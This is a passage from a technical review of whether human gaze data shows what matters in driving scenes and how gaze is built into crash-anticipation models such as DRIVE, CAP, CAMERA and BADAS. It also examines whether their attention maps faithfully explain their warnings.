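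Eleven cases are too few to rule out a modest difference in looking time, so some of these drivers may never have noticed the motorcycle. The experiment also doesn't show that forgetting made anyone pull out, since the drivers would have accepted the same gap about half the time anyway. But a gaze map would have shown a bright patch on the motorcycle in all eleven cases, even though none of the drivers could report the motorcycle a second or two later.

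In *Change Blindness and Anticipation in Naturalistic Driving*, Kondyli had 150 people drive through a virtual city and found more inattentional blindness in visually complex scenes, although drivers compensated by prioritizing critical events. Gaze may therefore be a weaker guide to what a driver noticed at a crowded junction than on an open road.

A driver can also notice an object without understanding it. Rakotonirainy, Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability in Automated Driving*, give the example of a driver who looks straight at a mattress on a motorway but can't readily work out what it means for the drive.

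Some recorded gaze data doesn't show what a driver was looking at. In *Data Limitations for Modeling Top-Down Effects on Drivers' Attention*, Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2024) found that 27% of the gaze data in DR(eye)VE came from blinks and saccades, the fast jumps the eyes make between resting points. People see very little during either, but the original gaze maps include both.

### Noticing without looking

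People see fine detail only with the fovea, which takes up 1% of the retina or less. Outside it, in peripheral vision, detail is poorer and objects that are close together are hard to identify. Vater, Wolfe and Rosenholtz (2022), in *Peripheral vision in real-world tasks*, reviewed 60 studies of driving, walking and flying and found that people still use peripheral vision for many things. Drivers use markings at the edge of their vision to stay in the middle of a lane, and they do worse when only one side has markings. They can also notice that a road sign has changed without looking directly at it, but they have to look at it to tell what it now shows. Vater and colleagues caution that a driver who doesn't look at an object may still be aware of it.

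Stapel, El Hassnaoui and Happee (2020), in *Measuring Driver Perception*, tested this on real roads. Thirteen drivers made 91 left turns at busy junctions in Delft, in a car that tracked their gaze and the other road users. About a minute after each turn, with the car parked, the driver picked out the road users they had just encountered from a set of pictures, more than half of which were decoys.

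One of the researchers also labelled each road user as relevant or irrelevant to the turn, mostly according to who had to give way to whom. (This is relevance under the rules of the road, and no model's output comes into it.) Their counts give the following breakdown, where "looked at" means that the driver's gaze came within two degrees of the road user:

| | Looked at | Recognized later | Never looked at | Recognized later |
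|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant to the turn | 257 | 103 (40%) | 96 | 33 (34%) |
| Irrelevant to the turn | 98 | 21 (21%) | 255 | 50 (20%) |

When relevance was held fixed, looking at a road user made surprisingly little difference to whether drivers recognized it. Drivers recognized 18% of even those road users who never came within ten degrees of their gaze. They picked only 7% of the decoys, so guessing can't account for the road users they recognized without looking.

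But the recognition test was a poor measure of awareness. Drivers rated its difficulty at 8.6 out of 10, and a minute is long enough to forget a particular car. Stapel and colleagues accept that the test underestimates what drivers knew at the time. They also used only the horizontal direction of gaze, so some apparent looks at a road user probably passed above or below it. A better test might well find a stronger connection between looking and awareness.

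Gaze predicted relevance much better than it predicted recognition. A statistical model using several gaze measures correctly classified 73% of road users as relevant or irrelevant, compared with 50% for guessing. The accuracy for recognition was also 73%, but always answering "not recognized" would have been right 71% of the time.

How much a single look reveals depends on how many of the road users matter. Drivers looked at 72.8% of the relevant ones and 27.8% of the irrelevant ones. If r is the share of road users who are relevant, then by Bayes' rule

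P(relevant | looked at) = 0.728r / (0.728r + 0.278(1 − r))

Half of the road users in this study were relevant to the driver's decision, and a road user the driver looked at had a 72% chance of being relevant. If only one in ten were relevant, as might happen on a street full of parked cars and people on the pavement, the same looking habits would lower that chance to 23%. A bright patch on a gaze map would then fall on an irrelevant road user about three times out of four.

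### Looking to make sure nothing is there

Drivers often look at a place to confirm that it's empty. *Eye Tracking in Driver Attention Research* (Ahlström, Kircher and colleagues, 2021) describes a driver who glances right before going straight across a junction and sees a cyclist riding away. A researcher who codes glances by object would record "cyclist", but the driver was most likely checking for traffic with priority, and the cyclist happened to be in the line of sight. In another example, a driver glances over a shoulder to check for overtaking cars, and the coder records "guardrail" because the driver's eyes landed there.

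In both examples, the look contributes to the decision because the driver learns from it that no car is coming. No object in the frame corresponds to the absence of a car, so a heat map can only highlight the cyclist or the guardrail. Erasing either one would not change the decision, but adding an approaching car would.

These checks are common. Kotseruba and Tsotsos looked at scenes in which the driver was giving way, turning or changing lanes. They estimate that a vehicle was in conflict with the driver's path in only 27% of these scenes in DR(eye)VE and 22% in BDD-A. The road was empty in the others.

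Where drivers look also depends on where they're going. In *Understanding and Modeling the Effects of Task and Context on Drivers' Gaze*, Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2023) cleaned up the DR(eye)VE gaze data, labelled each frame with the driver's manoeuvre, the kind of junction and who had priority, and tested existing gaze predictors on each kind of scene. All the predictors did worse when the driver had to give way. At junctions without traffic lights, the best of them had a KL divergence of 1.30 when the driver had priority and 2.58 when the driver had to give way.

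Kotseruba and Tsotsos also built a predictor, SCOUT, which can use information about the trip as well as the video. They gave it the next turn or lane change, the distance to the next junction and who would have priority there. At junctions without lights where the driver had to give way, this information lowered its KL divergence from 3.11 to 2.09. Over the whole test set the improvement was smaller, from 1.08 to 0.92.

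Some of the information that determines where a driver looks isn't in the video. Two drivers could see identical frames and look in different directions because one of them is about to turn left. A gaze map therefore partly reflects the driver's route, which isn't available to an anticipation model that receives only dashcam video.

Drivers also look at things that have little to do with danger. Eisma, Eijssen and de Winter (2022), in *What Attracts the Driver's Eye?*, found that people watching videos of a motorway drive looked at the speedometer when the road was fairly empty and little was happening. *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021) covers studies that found that bright, moving digital billboards distract drivers.

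### When the eyes arrive after the decision

Drivers usually look before they act. Kotseruba and Tsotsos take the typical delay to be about a second and use it to decide which frames before a junction to count.

In an emergency, drivers can respond to a hazard before looking directly at it. Vater and colleagues describe a study by Huestegge and Bröcker in which drivers located a hazard with peripheral vision and responded before their eyes reached it, because responding took priority over a closer look.

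This could easily happen at the junction. The video runs at ten frames per second, and the cyclist comes into view at frame 20. Suppose the driver is watching the van, notices something moving on the right and starts to brake at frame 28, but doesn't look directly at the cyclist until frame 30. The gaze map would highlight the van at frame 28, although the driver braked for the cyclist, and would highlight the cyclist only at frame 30, after the driver had decided to brake. Someone using gaze to explain the braking would naturally choose frame 28, when it started, and wrongly identify the van as the reason.

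A map that pools gaze over a whole second, as DR(eye)VE's maps do, would show both the van and the cyclist, but not which of them the driver looked at first.

The delays that Fang and colleagues measured on crash clips need the same care, because each delay is counted until the peak of the gaze map reaches the object. Viewers may have noticed the object sooner, so their gaze probably lagged behind their awareness in some clips.

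### Watching isn't driving

The MAAD dataset contains the gaze of people who watched DR(eye)VE's videos in a laboratory. DR(eye)VE includes the driver's gaze for the same videos, so researchers can directly compare gaze while driving with gaze while only watching.

Kotseruba and Tsotsos compared the gaze of drivers with that of people watching the video. When the driver had priority, the gaze patterns were similar. When the driver had to give way, drivers' gaze clustered at both sides of the frame as they checked mirrors or looked out of the side windows, while viewers' gaze stayed closer to the middle. At one three-way junction, the driver checked the side road repeatedly, while viewers mostly watched the centre of the frame or passing vehicles.

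Many viewers didn't check the side road and saw other vehicles only when they entered the frame. They could hardly have done otherwise, because the camera covers at most 120 degrees, compared with about 200 for human vision, and turning their heads in front of a monitor wouldn't show them more of the road. In the junction crash, a driver might look right before the cyclist appears in the dashcam video, but a viewer has no reason to.

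This seems to conflict with Xia and colleagues' finding that laboratory gaze maps covered more road users than the drivers' own maps. Besides pooling, a possible reason is that laboratory viewers don't have to steer. Eisma and colleagues cite research showing that people supervising an automated car look at the road ahead less than people who are driving, and they attribute this to the visual demands of keeping in lane. Laboratory viewers are also free of those demands, so they have more time to look at pedestrians in the frame, and they can't look at anything outside it.

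Viewers' gaze also depends on the instructions they receive. Eisma and colleagues showed 20 students the same three motorway videos under three sets of instructions, and the students' gaze shifted with the task. In every condition, they had to monitor the car as if it were driving itself. In one they had no other task, in another they also pressed a key whenever the speed crossed 100 km/h, and in the third they also held down a key while a vehicle was alongside.

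Some of the difference between gaze in BDD-A and DADA-2000 may therefore come from what the researchers asked viewers to imagine, rather than from the difference between braking and crashing. Biswas (2024), in *Eye Gaze for Intelligent Driving*, argues that researchers should record gaze while people are actually driving, because a driver's actions constantly change what there is to see. He recommends simulators because recording real drivers in dangerous situations is unsafe.

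### What an average hides

Averaging over viewers removes some accidental glances, but it also makes short, necessary ones look unimportant. Suppose five people each spend 0.4 seconds of a four-second approach to a junction checking the road on the left. If they check at different times, the average map puts about 10% of the gaze on the left and most of the rest on the road ahead. The check appears only faintly on the map, even though all five people made it and perhaps none would have driven on without it.

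The average also discards the order of the glances. Ahlström and colleagues note that a driver probably first looks down a main road to see whether anything is coming, and may look again to judge whether the gap is long enough. Both looks would brighten the same part of the map. In the motorcycle experiment, drivers who forgot the motorcycle differed most clearly from those who reported it in what they did after looking at it, so a map that adds up gaze on the motorcycle would be much the same for both groups.

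Pooling gaze across drivers can also mix levels of skill. Eisma and colleagues summarize research in which experienced drivers were better at detecting hazards and their early signs, looked more widely from side to side, and spent less time looking at the centre of the road. An average over novices and experts describes neither group and tends to underweight places that only experts know to check. A researcher who wants gaze to show what matters should probably prefer data from experts.

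Expert drivers scan more widely, which may be because they are better at identifying hazards or because they have more mental capacity to spare. If they have capacity to spare, some of their extra looks would be at things they don't use in their decisions.

### The case for gaze

Gaze is still informative. The Delft drivers looked at relevant road users far more often than at irrelevant ones, and few easy measurements of a driver would indicate relevance as well. In *Systematic Observation of an Expert Driver's Gaze Strategy*, Lappi, Rinkkala and Pekkanen (2017) found that an expert driver on a real road hardly ever looked at general scenery. He looked at the road by default and elsewhere when there was a specific, relevant target, apparently guided by peripheral vision. This is a study of one expert, and Palazzi and colleagues found that their eight drivers looked more at buildings and trees,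 but it suggests that skilled drivers' gaze can be quite selective.

Noticing hazards is also associated with safer driving. According to *Exploring hazard anticipation and stress while driving*, hazard perception is the only driving skill that researchers have consistently implicated in crashes. In the usual test, drivers try to detect potential hazards in filmed road scenes. The results somewhat predict who will have collisions, and they distinguish novices from experienced drivers. Drivers generally have to look at a hazard to identify it in detail, so looking early probably helps. However, the tests measure detection, so they support the value of looking early only indirectly.

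The most promising approach is to measure awareness and importance separately. Biswas recorded people's gaze as they drove in a virtual-reality simulator and pressed buttons to show which road users they were aware of. He then trained a network to predict awareness of each road user from the driver's recent gaze and the surrounding scene. He counted a road user as important if changing how it moved altered the planned path of the driver's car. His proposed system alerts the driver to important road users the driver seems to have missed.

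This design uses gaze to estimate what the driver knows, which is much closer to what an eye tracker measures, and uses an intervention test to determine which objects are important. Biswas also studied collision warnings from real cars and found that the vast majority were unnecessary. Taking the driver's attention into account improved both precision and recall.

### Should a model depend on the same things?

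Even if a driver's gaze showed exactly what they used to make a good decision, it wouldn't follow that a model should depend on the same parts of the frame.

People move their eyes because they see detail in only one small area at a time, whereas a network can process the whole frame at once. Stapel and colleagues point out that machine perception doesn't lose vigilance over a long drive. A driver who has already seen a parked lorry can remember it and look elsewhere, but an anticipation model working from a short run of frames may have to detect it in the current image. If the model's attribution map is bright on the lorry and the gaze map is dark there, neither the driver nor the model has necessarily made a mistake.

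Steering is an even clearer case, because drivers stay in lane partly by using markings they don't look at. A steering model that depends on those markings would score badly against a gaze map, even though human drivers depend on them too. A better gaze map wouldn't help, because the drivers really were looking elsewhere.

Biswas asks whether automated driving systems can learn anything from human attention if the aim is to surpass it. He proposes treating gaze as an informed prior, a starting assumption that other evidence can override. This seems reasonable for accident anticipation, where the training labels record only whether and when a crash happened. Gaze at least suggests where in the frame to look for the reason, and experiments on the models can then test that suggestion.

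A warning system is most useful when the driver has missed something, which is also when the driver's gaze is the worst guide to danger. Five of the sixteen drivers who failed to report a motorcycle never looked at it. Their gaze maps would be dark where the motorcycle was, and a network trained to copy them would learn to overlook it too. Using the gaze of several attentive viewers instead of the driver's reduces this problem, provided the motorcycle is inside the frame.

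## How is gaze built into models that anticipate crashes, and what does it add?

Some crash-anticipation models multiply their image features by a predicted gaze map, some are trained to reproduce gaze as a second task, and some take recorded gaze as an input. In robotics, researchers have recently tried penalizing a model when its attention weights differ from gaze.

All of these designs can produce a heat map over a video frame, but what the map means depends on whether the network uses it to compute the risk score. If it does, changing the map can change the score. If the map comes from a side branch, an engineer could delete that branch after training without changing any score, so the map can show what the model focuses on only indirectly. Even a map that the network uses may not faithfully explain the score.

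### How DRIVE works

The clearest early case is a model by Bao, Yu and Kong (2021), in *DRIVE*, which predicts where a driver would look and uses the prediction to compute the risk score. At each time step it does the following:

1. A saliency network, which estimates where people look in an image, draws a map of the whole frame. This is the bottom-up map, S_bu, and it depends only on what is in the picture.
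2. The model blurs the frame everywhere except around a fixation point that it predicted one step earlier, roughly as human vision loses detail away from the fovea. The same saliency network then maps the blurred frame, which gives the top-down map, S_td.
3. The model combines the two maps: S = (1 − ρ)S_bu + ρS_td.
4. The saliency network also produces 64 channels of image features on a 60 by 80 grid. The model multiplies every channel by S, cell by cell, then keeps only each channel's largest value and its average. This leaves 128 numbers.
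5. A small network compresses these numbers, and two branches with a memory of earlier steps turn them into a risk score and the next fixation point.

The mixing weight ρ equals the latest risk score, up to a cap m that the researchers choose. The map mostly reflects the whole scene when the score is low, and gives more weight to the area around the predicted fixation as the score rises.

Bao and colleagues train the two branches by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries different outputs and a formula rewards the good ones. The reward at each step is the sum of an anticipation reward and a fixation reward.

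The anticipation reward is zero if the risk score is on the wrong side of the warning threshold. If it is on the right side, the reward in a crash clip is

w(t) = (e^(tₐ − t) − 1) / (e^(tₐ) − 1)

where t is the current time and tₐ is when the crash begins. After that the reward is zero. In the junction crash, tₐ is 4 seconds and the cyclist comes into view at 2 seconds. If time is in seconds, a score above the threshold earns 1 on the first frame but only 0.12 when the cyclist appears. The formula therefore pays about eight times as much for a warning given before there is any cyclist to see. False alarms on ordinary clips earn nothing, which limits how far the model can exploit this, but the reward still encourages it to use early cues other than the object that gets hit.

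The fixation reward is exp(−d²/η), where d is the distance between the predicted and recorded fixations, in coordinates scaled to the frame size. With η at 0.1, as in the experiments, the reward is 0.90 for a miss of a tenth of the frame and 0.08 for a miss of half the frame.

The model is rewarded for matching people's gaze only after the crash has begun. In the five-second crash clips, the crash begins in the last second, so the model gets no such reward during the first four seconds, when a warning would be most useful. An extra loss term for fixation errors also applies only after the crash has begun.

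Gaze still affects the earlier frames through the saliency network, which Bao and colleagues had trained on gaze from DADA-2000, the set of crash clips with laboratory gaze, and then frozen before this training started. That network produces the two maps and the features that the maps multiply.

### What gaze adds to DRIVE's accuracy

Bao and colleagues judge the warnings by AUC, the probability that a crash clip gets a higher score than an ordinary one. DRIVE reached 72.27% on DADA-2000, compared with 60.19% for the best of three earlier methods. One of those methods warned earlier, with a mean time-to-accident of 3.89 seconds against DRIVE's 3.66.

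Removing the fixation branch and the parts of the training that went with it caused a large drop in AUC, to 61.91%. Other changes had nearly as large an effect. Replacing reinforcement learning with ordinary supervised training lowered AUC to 63.96%, and removing the network that compresses the 128 numbers lowered it to 66.21%.

The version without fixation prediction apparently kept the saliency network, so it still drew on gaze. It also lost its second look at the scene, because without a fixation point the model has nowhere to centre the sharp part of the blurred frame. A model trained to fixate on the middle of the road, or on whatever another clip's viewers looked at, would keep the second look and lose only the information in the gaze. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the ten-point difference came from human gaze.

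DRIVE achieved its best result without predicting fixations. The DAD dashcam dataset has no recorded gaze, so Bao and colleagues removed the fixation branch and the top-down map. The model reached an AUC of 93.82% on DAD, compared with 71.57% for the best earlier method. Its saliency network had presumably still learned from DADA-2000's gaze data, so the model wasn't entirely free of gaze information. But most of the 22-point lead must have come from something other than predicting fixations.

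### Does DRIVE's map explain its score?

DRIVE multiplies the image features by its attention map, so its output depends on the map. Bao and colleagues argue that this makes the model "introspectively explainable", unlike methods that add an explanation afterwards.

They tested this by changing the map in the trained model, either removing it by setting S to 1 everywhere or inverting it by replacing S with 1 − S. Both changes lowered recall and frame-level AUC. They concluded that the learned attention "serves as the causality of the outcome from the agent".

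This is an intervention test, which few researchers in this field had run. It shows that the model uses the map, but not which object led to a particular warning, because each change affects the whole frame. If the map is bright on the cyclist and the researchers set it to 1 everywhere, the van, the road and the sky all gain weight relative to the cyclist, and any of these changes could worsen the score.

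Performance may also have dropped because the two branches had only ever received features weighted by ordinary maps. A flat or inverted map gives them unfamiliar input, and networks often do worse on unfamiliar input whatever it contains. A better test would be to swap in a normal map from a different clip. If performance fell just as far, it would mean the model needs a map that fits the scene.

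Even an unaltered map can mislead about a single object. Suppose the map S is 0.9 on the van and 0.6 on the cyclist, and a channel that responds to things moving across the road is 0.2 at the van and 2.0 at the cyclist. Multiplying the channel by S gives 0.18 for the van and 1.2 for the cyclist. The model keeps the cyclist's value because it is larger, although the map is brighter on the van.

The map also depends partly on earlier risk scores. Suppose the cyclist has a value of 0.3 in the bottom-up map and 0.9 in the top-down map. With a risk score of 0.2, the combined map gives the cyclist 0.42. If the score then jumps to 0.8 and the cap m is 0.5, the cyclist gets 0.60 at the next step. The cyclist becomes brighter here because the score has already gone up, but someone watching the video would see the change around the time of the warning and might think that the cyclist triggered it.

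Bao and colleagues also compared the maps with recorded gaze. They report a "strong correlation" between visual attention and accident anticipation, because letting ρ follow the risk score gave both more human-like maps and better warnings than fixing ρ in advance. But their results for different values of the cap m don't fit that pattern:

| Cap on the top-down map | Correlation with gaze | KL divergence from gaze | Anticipation AUC |
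|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.331 | 2.654 | 0.659 |
| 0.8 | 0.226 | 2.986 | 0.726 |
| 1.0 | 0.143 | 7.836 | 0.679 |

The setting closest to human gaze gave the worst warnings. A better match with gaze therefore doesn't guarantee a better model, though three settings are too few to show that human-like maps do harm. The headline AUC of 72.27% is much closer to the result for a cap of 0.8 than for a cap of 0.5, which Bao and colleagues give as their default. So the most accurate version of DRIVE probably isn't the one with the most human-like map.

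### Gaze as a second training task

A simpler approach is to train the network to reproduce gaze alongside its main task of anticipating crashes. *Cognitive Accident Prediction in Driving Scenes* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) does this with a model called CAP, trained on DADA-2000 clips with gaze maps and short written descriptions of the scene. In normal use, CAP needs only the video, with a placeholder phrase in place of the description.

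CAP divides each frame into 49 patches and combines them with 15 pieces of text, giving 64 sets of features. One branch of the network takes the largest value of each feature across all 64 sets, combines these values with earlier frames and outputs the risk score. A second branch turns the same features into a gaze map. The training loss is the KL divergence between this map and the recorded gaze map, plus five times the loss on the risk score.

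The gaze map is therefore off the path, and it could highlight the cyclist while the risk branch relied on the van.

A side branch can still improve the warnings, because training adjusts the shared layers to serve both tasks. If people looked at the cyclist, the shared features must contain enough information for the gaze branch to locate the cyclist, and the risk branch can use that information too. This should help most when crash labels are scarce, as they were here, with only 512 training videos.

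Fang and colleagues trained CAP with and without the gaze task:

| Model | AUC | Average precision | Time-to-accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRIVE | 0.727 | 0.690 | 3.66 s |
| CAP without the gaze task | 0.774 | 0.701 | 3.74 s |
| CAP with the gaze task | 0.833 | 0.744 | 4.02 s |

This is a cleaner test than DRIVE's ablation because the path to the risk score is the same in both versions of CAP. All three measures improved with gaze. But the test clips come from just 168 videos and overlap heavily, and each model has only one figure, with no indication of how much it varies between training runs. In another comparison on the same test set, Fang and colleagues give DRIVE's AUC as 0.69 instead of 0.727, a difference more than half the size of the gain from gaze.

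CAP also beat DRIVE without any gaze training, so the choice of network seems to matter about as much as gaze does.

CAP's own gaze maps had a KL divergence of 1.88 from recorded gaze, better than the 2.19 of the gaze predictor that came with DADA-2000, but their correlation with recorded gaze was worse, at 0.39 against 0.50. Fang and colleagues take this to mean that CAP finds the right places but gets the shape of the map wrong.

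The gaze task may improve accuracy for reasons unrelated to gaze. Almost any second task can stop a network from memorizing a small training set, so predicting the outlines of vehicles, or even a bright patch in the middle of the road, might have helped too. Fang and colleagues compared training with the gaze task to training with no second task, so their result doesn't establish whether the improvement depends on gaze.

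### Gaze as an input

*Eyes on the Road, Mind Beyond Vision* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents CAMERA, a model that takes gaze as an input rather than predicting it. The model estimates the risk by combining features from video frames, written descriptions of the scene and maps of the driver's attention.

CAMERA also uses gaze to decide when to warn. Its threshold is

τ = 0.5 + λ₁E − λ₂C

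where E is the entropy of the gaze map, a measure of how spread out the gaze is, and C measures the complexity of the scene from the text features. The model learns λ₁ and λ₂, which can't exceed 0.2, and the threshold stays between 0.3 and 0.7.

Suppose both λs and the complexity are 0.2, and E runs from 0 to 1. If everyone is looking at the cyclist and E is 0.1, the warning threshold is 0.48. If people's gaze is divided between the cyclist, the van and the road and E is 0.9, the threshold rises to 0.64. A risk score of 0.6 would trigger a warning only in the first case.

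Zhang and colleagues designed the threshold to reduce false alarms. In one of their crash clips, the system warned at a score of 0.4, a quarter of a second before a fixed threshold would have. But gaze seems to have the wrong effect for some drivers. The formula makes the system slower to warn a driver whose eyes are darting around, even though that driver may not have found the hazard yet.

In CAMERA, gaze feeds into the output through both the combined features and the threshold. The model calculates its risk map and risk score from the same internal states, but it doesn't use the map to calculate the score. Part of the loss trains the map to match the driver's gaze, which is already an input, so the network could do well on this part largely by copying that input. A close match between the map and gaze would then reveal very little about why the system gave a warning.

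(Zhang and colleagues also display the attention features that CAMERA produces while combining its inputs. Those are on the path, although they are only one of several things that go into the score.)

CAMERA had an average precision of 0.81 and an AUC of 0.90 on DADA-2000, compared with 0.75 and 0.82 for CAP. It's hard to say what gaze contributed, because the ablation never removes gaze alone. It removes the entire module that processes the frames, text and gaze, which lowers average precision to 0.66. The text could account for much of the improvement, since it can describe the hazard outright, as in "a motorbike runs red light".

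A car using CAMERA as designed would also need an eye tracker, and a single driver's gaze would be noisier than the pooled gaze in DADA-2000. Zhang and colleagues list the need for high-resolution gaze data as a remaining problem.

### Penalizing attention that departs from gaze

Gaze regularization trains the attention weights themselves to resemble gaze. The training loss becomes

loss = task loss + λ × (KL divergence between gaze and attention)

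where λ sets the strength of the penalty. After training, the model needs no gaze data.

*Gaze-VLM* (Pani and Yang, 2025) applied this penalty to first-person video of everyday activities, using gaze recorded from the camera wearers. The model had to describe what the wearer was doing or would do next. The penalty raised the similarity scores between its descriptions and the reference texts by about 7% for current activities and up to 11% for future ones.

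The same two researchers, Pani and Yang, then tried the method on robots that pick up and move objects (*Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation*, 2026). They used predicted gaze because robot datasets rarely include recorded human gaze. Across four groups of simulated tasks, average success rose from 82.0% to 90.8%. On a physical robot, success at placing a cube on a plate rose from 32% to 44%.

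The gain depended on keeping λ, which scales the penalty, small. The average success rate was 90.8% with λ at 0.001, 82.2% at 0.01 and 41.6% at 10. Suppose people's gaze puts 0.6 on the road, 0.3 on a cyclist and 0.1 on a van, while the model's attention weights are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7. The KL divergence is 0.79. At a λ of 0.001, this adds less than a thousandth to the loss, which nudges the weights towards gaze when the task loss doesn't push them elsewhere. At a λ of 10, it adds 7.9, and the network may learn to copy gaze and do worse at the task.

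The two studies also calculate the KL divergence in opposite directions. The robot study uses Σ G log(G/S), where G is gaze and S is the model's attention, which is large when the model gives little attention to something people looked at. The study of first-person video uses Σ S log(S/G), which is large when the model attends to something people didn't look at. Drivers often follow lane markings with peripheral vision, so the second version would penalize a steering model for attending to them. The first would penalize this little, as long as the model also attended to what drivers looked at.

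Both versions mislead the model when people overlook a hazard. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) describes a DADA-2000 clip in which people keep looking at the vehicle that caused a crash and miss approaching motorcycles and pedestrians that could be involved in a second one. Fang and colleagues show a similar failure near a bright tunnel exit, where people miss an overtaking car.

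The model uses attention weights to compute its output, but the map that the penalty shapes may be only a small part of what it uses. In the robot study, this map comes from a single query that summarizes the written instruction, in the last layer of the vision-language part of the network. The part that chooses the robot's movements has its own queries, so it could use regions that have little weight in the map. Because training pushes only this one map towards gaze, the map could also become more human-like than the rest of the network.

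The penalty made the map more human-like. Pani and Yang found that the ten image patches with the highest attention weights, out of 256, contained 19% of the predicted gaze without the penalty and 51% with it. Since the penalty trains the model to increase this share, the increase shows that the training worked but gives little evidence about whether the map is faithful.

### Better accuracy or only a better-looking map?

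Gaze training could improve a model's accuracy, its map, or both. When accuracy improves, the cause could be what people looked at or merely the effect of having any penalty on attention at all. The robot study has the controls needed to tell these apart. On one group of ten tasks, Pani and Yang replaced the gaze maps with two alternatives:

| What the penalty pulls attention towards | Success rate |
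|---|---|
| Predicted gaze of people doing a task | 95.5% |
| Predicted gaze of people freely viewing images | 86.3% |
| Nothing (no penalty) | 85.9% |
| All patches equally | 57.1% |

Spreading attention evenly did a lot of harm, so adding a penalty is not enough to help. Saliency maps, which mark what stands out in an image, made almost no difference. The benefit seems to come specifically from where people look while doing a task. *GazeAct* (2026) supports this with gaze recorded from people controlling a robot remotely. Real gaze gave the highest success rate on every task, ahead of a saliency model, an even spread and a patch in the centre of the image. The comparison with the central patch is especially relevant to driving, because much of drivers' gaze falls on the middle of the road.

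The gain varied a lot between tasks in the robot study, though. Success at picking up a bowl next to a plate rose from 50% to 100%, and this one task accounts for about half the average gain. The model trained with gaze did worse on two of the other nine tasks.

None of the three crash-anticipation studies has comparable controls. DRIVE and CAP both became more accurate when their designers added gaze, so the effect probably isn't confined to appearance. But nobody has trained either model on a fixed central patch, on saliency maps, or on gaze from the wrong clip. On DR(eye)VE, an average gaze map predicted drivers' gaze almost as well as a trained network did, so a fixed central patch might provide much of the benefit that real gaze does.

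The robot results may not carry over to crash anticipation either. People handling objects usually look at what they're about to touch. Also, the gaze in *GazeAct* came from the people controlling the robot, whereas the gaze in DADA-2000 came from viewers who weren't driving.

Planning models for driving are starting to use gaze too. *FocusDrive* (2026) presents a planner that learns to predict drivers' gaze from W3DA and then reasons about selected parts of the scene. Added annotations mark what to focus on in 13.1% of the planner's training scenes. The paper evaluates gaze prediction and planning separately, and also tests the planner without the selected visual features. This last test matters most for explanation, because a planner could predict gaze very well and still plan its path from something else.

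### Anticipating collisions without gaze

Some of the most accurate recent models don't use gaze. *Observe Before You Alert* (2026) lists transformers guided by driver attention among current approaches to crash anticipation, and describes training models on very large dashcam collections as a complementary approach. The main example of the latter is BADAS, from the dashcam company Nexar.

In *BADAS*, Goldshmidt, Scott and colleagues (2025) took V-JEPA2, a video network trained to predict hidden parts of videos, and trained it further on 40,000 dashcam clips. They argue that the main problem with earlier models was the data. They reviewed the crashes in existing test sets and found that 92% of those in DAD and 40.5% of those in DADA-2000 didn't involve the car with the camera.

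DRIVE's 93.82% on DAD therefore mostly measures how well it anticipates other people's crashes. In DADA-2000, viewers naturally look at a collision two lanes away, so a model trained on their gaze learns to highlight it. The resulting map would be plausible and could even be faithful, but the driver may not need a warning about a collision that doesn't threaten the car.

The first version of BADAS gave only a risk score. In *Beyond the Beep*, Goldshmidt, Scott and colleagues (2026) expanded the training set to 178,500 videos for BADAS-2.0 and added heat maps, which they describe as showing "which scene elements drive each prediction". The model reached an AUC of 0.991 on the DADA-2000 crashes that involve the filming car, which shows that a model can anticipate crashes very well without gaze. The gap between this score and CAP's 0.833 doesn't show that gaze is useless, because CAP's score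 comes from different clips and a far smaller training set.

The heat maps come from the model's attention weights between patches of the video. The researchers average these weights over several late layers and over time, favouring recent frames. The model divides its two seconds of video into eight steps, and step t, counting from 0 to 7, gets a weight proportional to exp((t − 7)/2). The last quarter-second therefore makes up 40% of the map and the first quarter-second about 1%. If the cyclist's movement two seconds ago raised the risk score, the map would barely show it. The researchers chose this time weighting for the map, and the model doesn't use it to calculate the score.

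BADAS-2.0 uses the individual attention weights to calculate its score, but not the averaged map. It also gives every patch equal weight when it pools the final features for the score. By then each patch's features contain information from elsewhere in the frame, so a bright patch over the van doesn't necessarily mean that the van's own appearance affected the score.

Goldshmidt and colleagues did test the maps, by checking whether the brightest pixel fell inside a box that people had drawn around the danger. The table compares these results with the accuracy of the warnings. F1, which combines precision and recall into one number, is measured on clips of rarer situations such as animals, cyclists and fog, and the false alarm rate is measured on a separate test set.

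| Model | Brightest pixel inside the danger box | F1 | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BADAS-1.0 | 49.8% | 0.875 | 10.9% |
| BADAS-2.0 | 52.4% | 0.964 | 4.6% |
| BADAS-2.0-Flash | 72.1% | 0.938 | 9.7% |
| BADAS-2.0-Flash-Lite | 69.8% | 0.927 | 12.2% |

Placing the brightest pixel at random would succeed 11.5% of the time, so all four models do much better than chance. Always placing it in the middle of the road would be a harder baseline, since objects about to hit the front of the car are often there.

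As with DRIVE, the model that gives the best warnings doesn't have the best-looking maps. BADAS-2.0 has the highest F1 and the fewest false alarms, but its map misses the danger box almost half the time. The two smaller models have much tidier maps, which Goldshmidt and colleagues attribute to pre-training on millions of unlabelled driving videos. Perhaps the large model uses more of the scene, or its averaged attention weights are a worse guide to what it uses. The boxes can't show which explanation is right, because they mark where people saw danger rather than what the model used.

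Goldshmidt and colleagues call the maps a "post-hoc proxy" and would like to replace them with outlines of whole objects, learned together with the risk score. They have also trained a separate language model that takes a frame marked with boxes from the heat map and writes a reason for each warning. This model can describe a hazard correctly even if the risk score was based on something else. To find out what the score depends on, they would have to cover the highlighted region and run BADAS again, which their evaluation of the maps doesn't do.

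## Do models attend to the same things as people before a crash?

Goldshmidt and colleagues tested their heat maps against boxes that people had drawn around the danger. A more common test is to show people the same clips, record their gaze, and score how well it matches the model's map. A good match can't support both the claim that the model focuses on the right things and the claim that the map explains the model well, but researchers have used it as evidence for each. One of the first studies of this kind already had this problem.

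### Twelve viewers and a hundred clips

Karim and colleagues trained their recurrent network on the Car Crash Dataset and made Grad-CAM maps of its accident score. They picked 100 of the dataset's test clips at random, half with a crash and half without, and showed them to 12 people with three months to 18 years of driving experience. The viewers imagined they were driving while an eye tracker logged about 144 gaze points per frame.

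The researchers scored the match mainly with NSS, where chance is 0. They scored three other attribution methods on the same network in the same way:

| Method | NSS, crash clips | NSS, ordinary clips | AUC, crash clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.23 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| XGrad-CAM | 1.23 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 1.13 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
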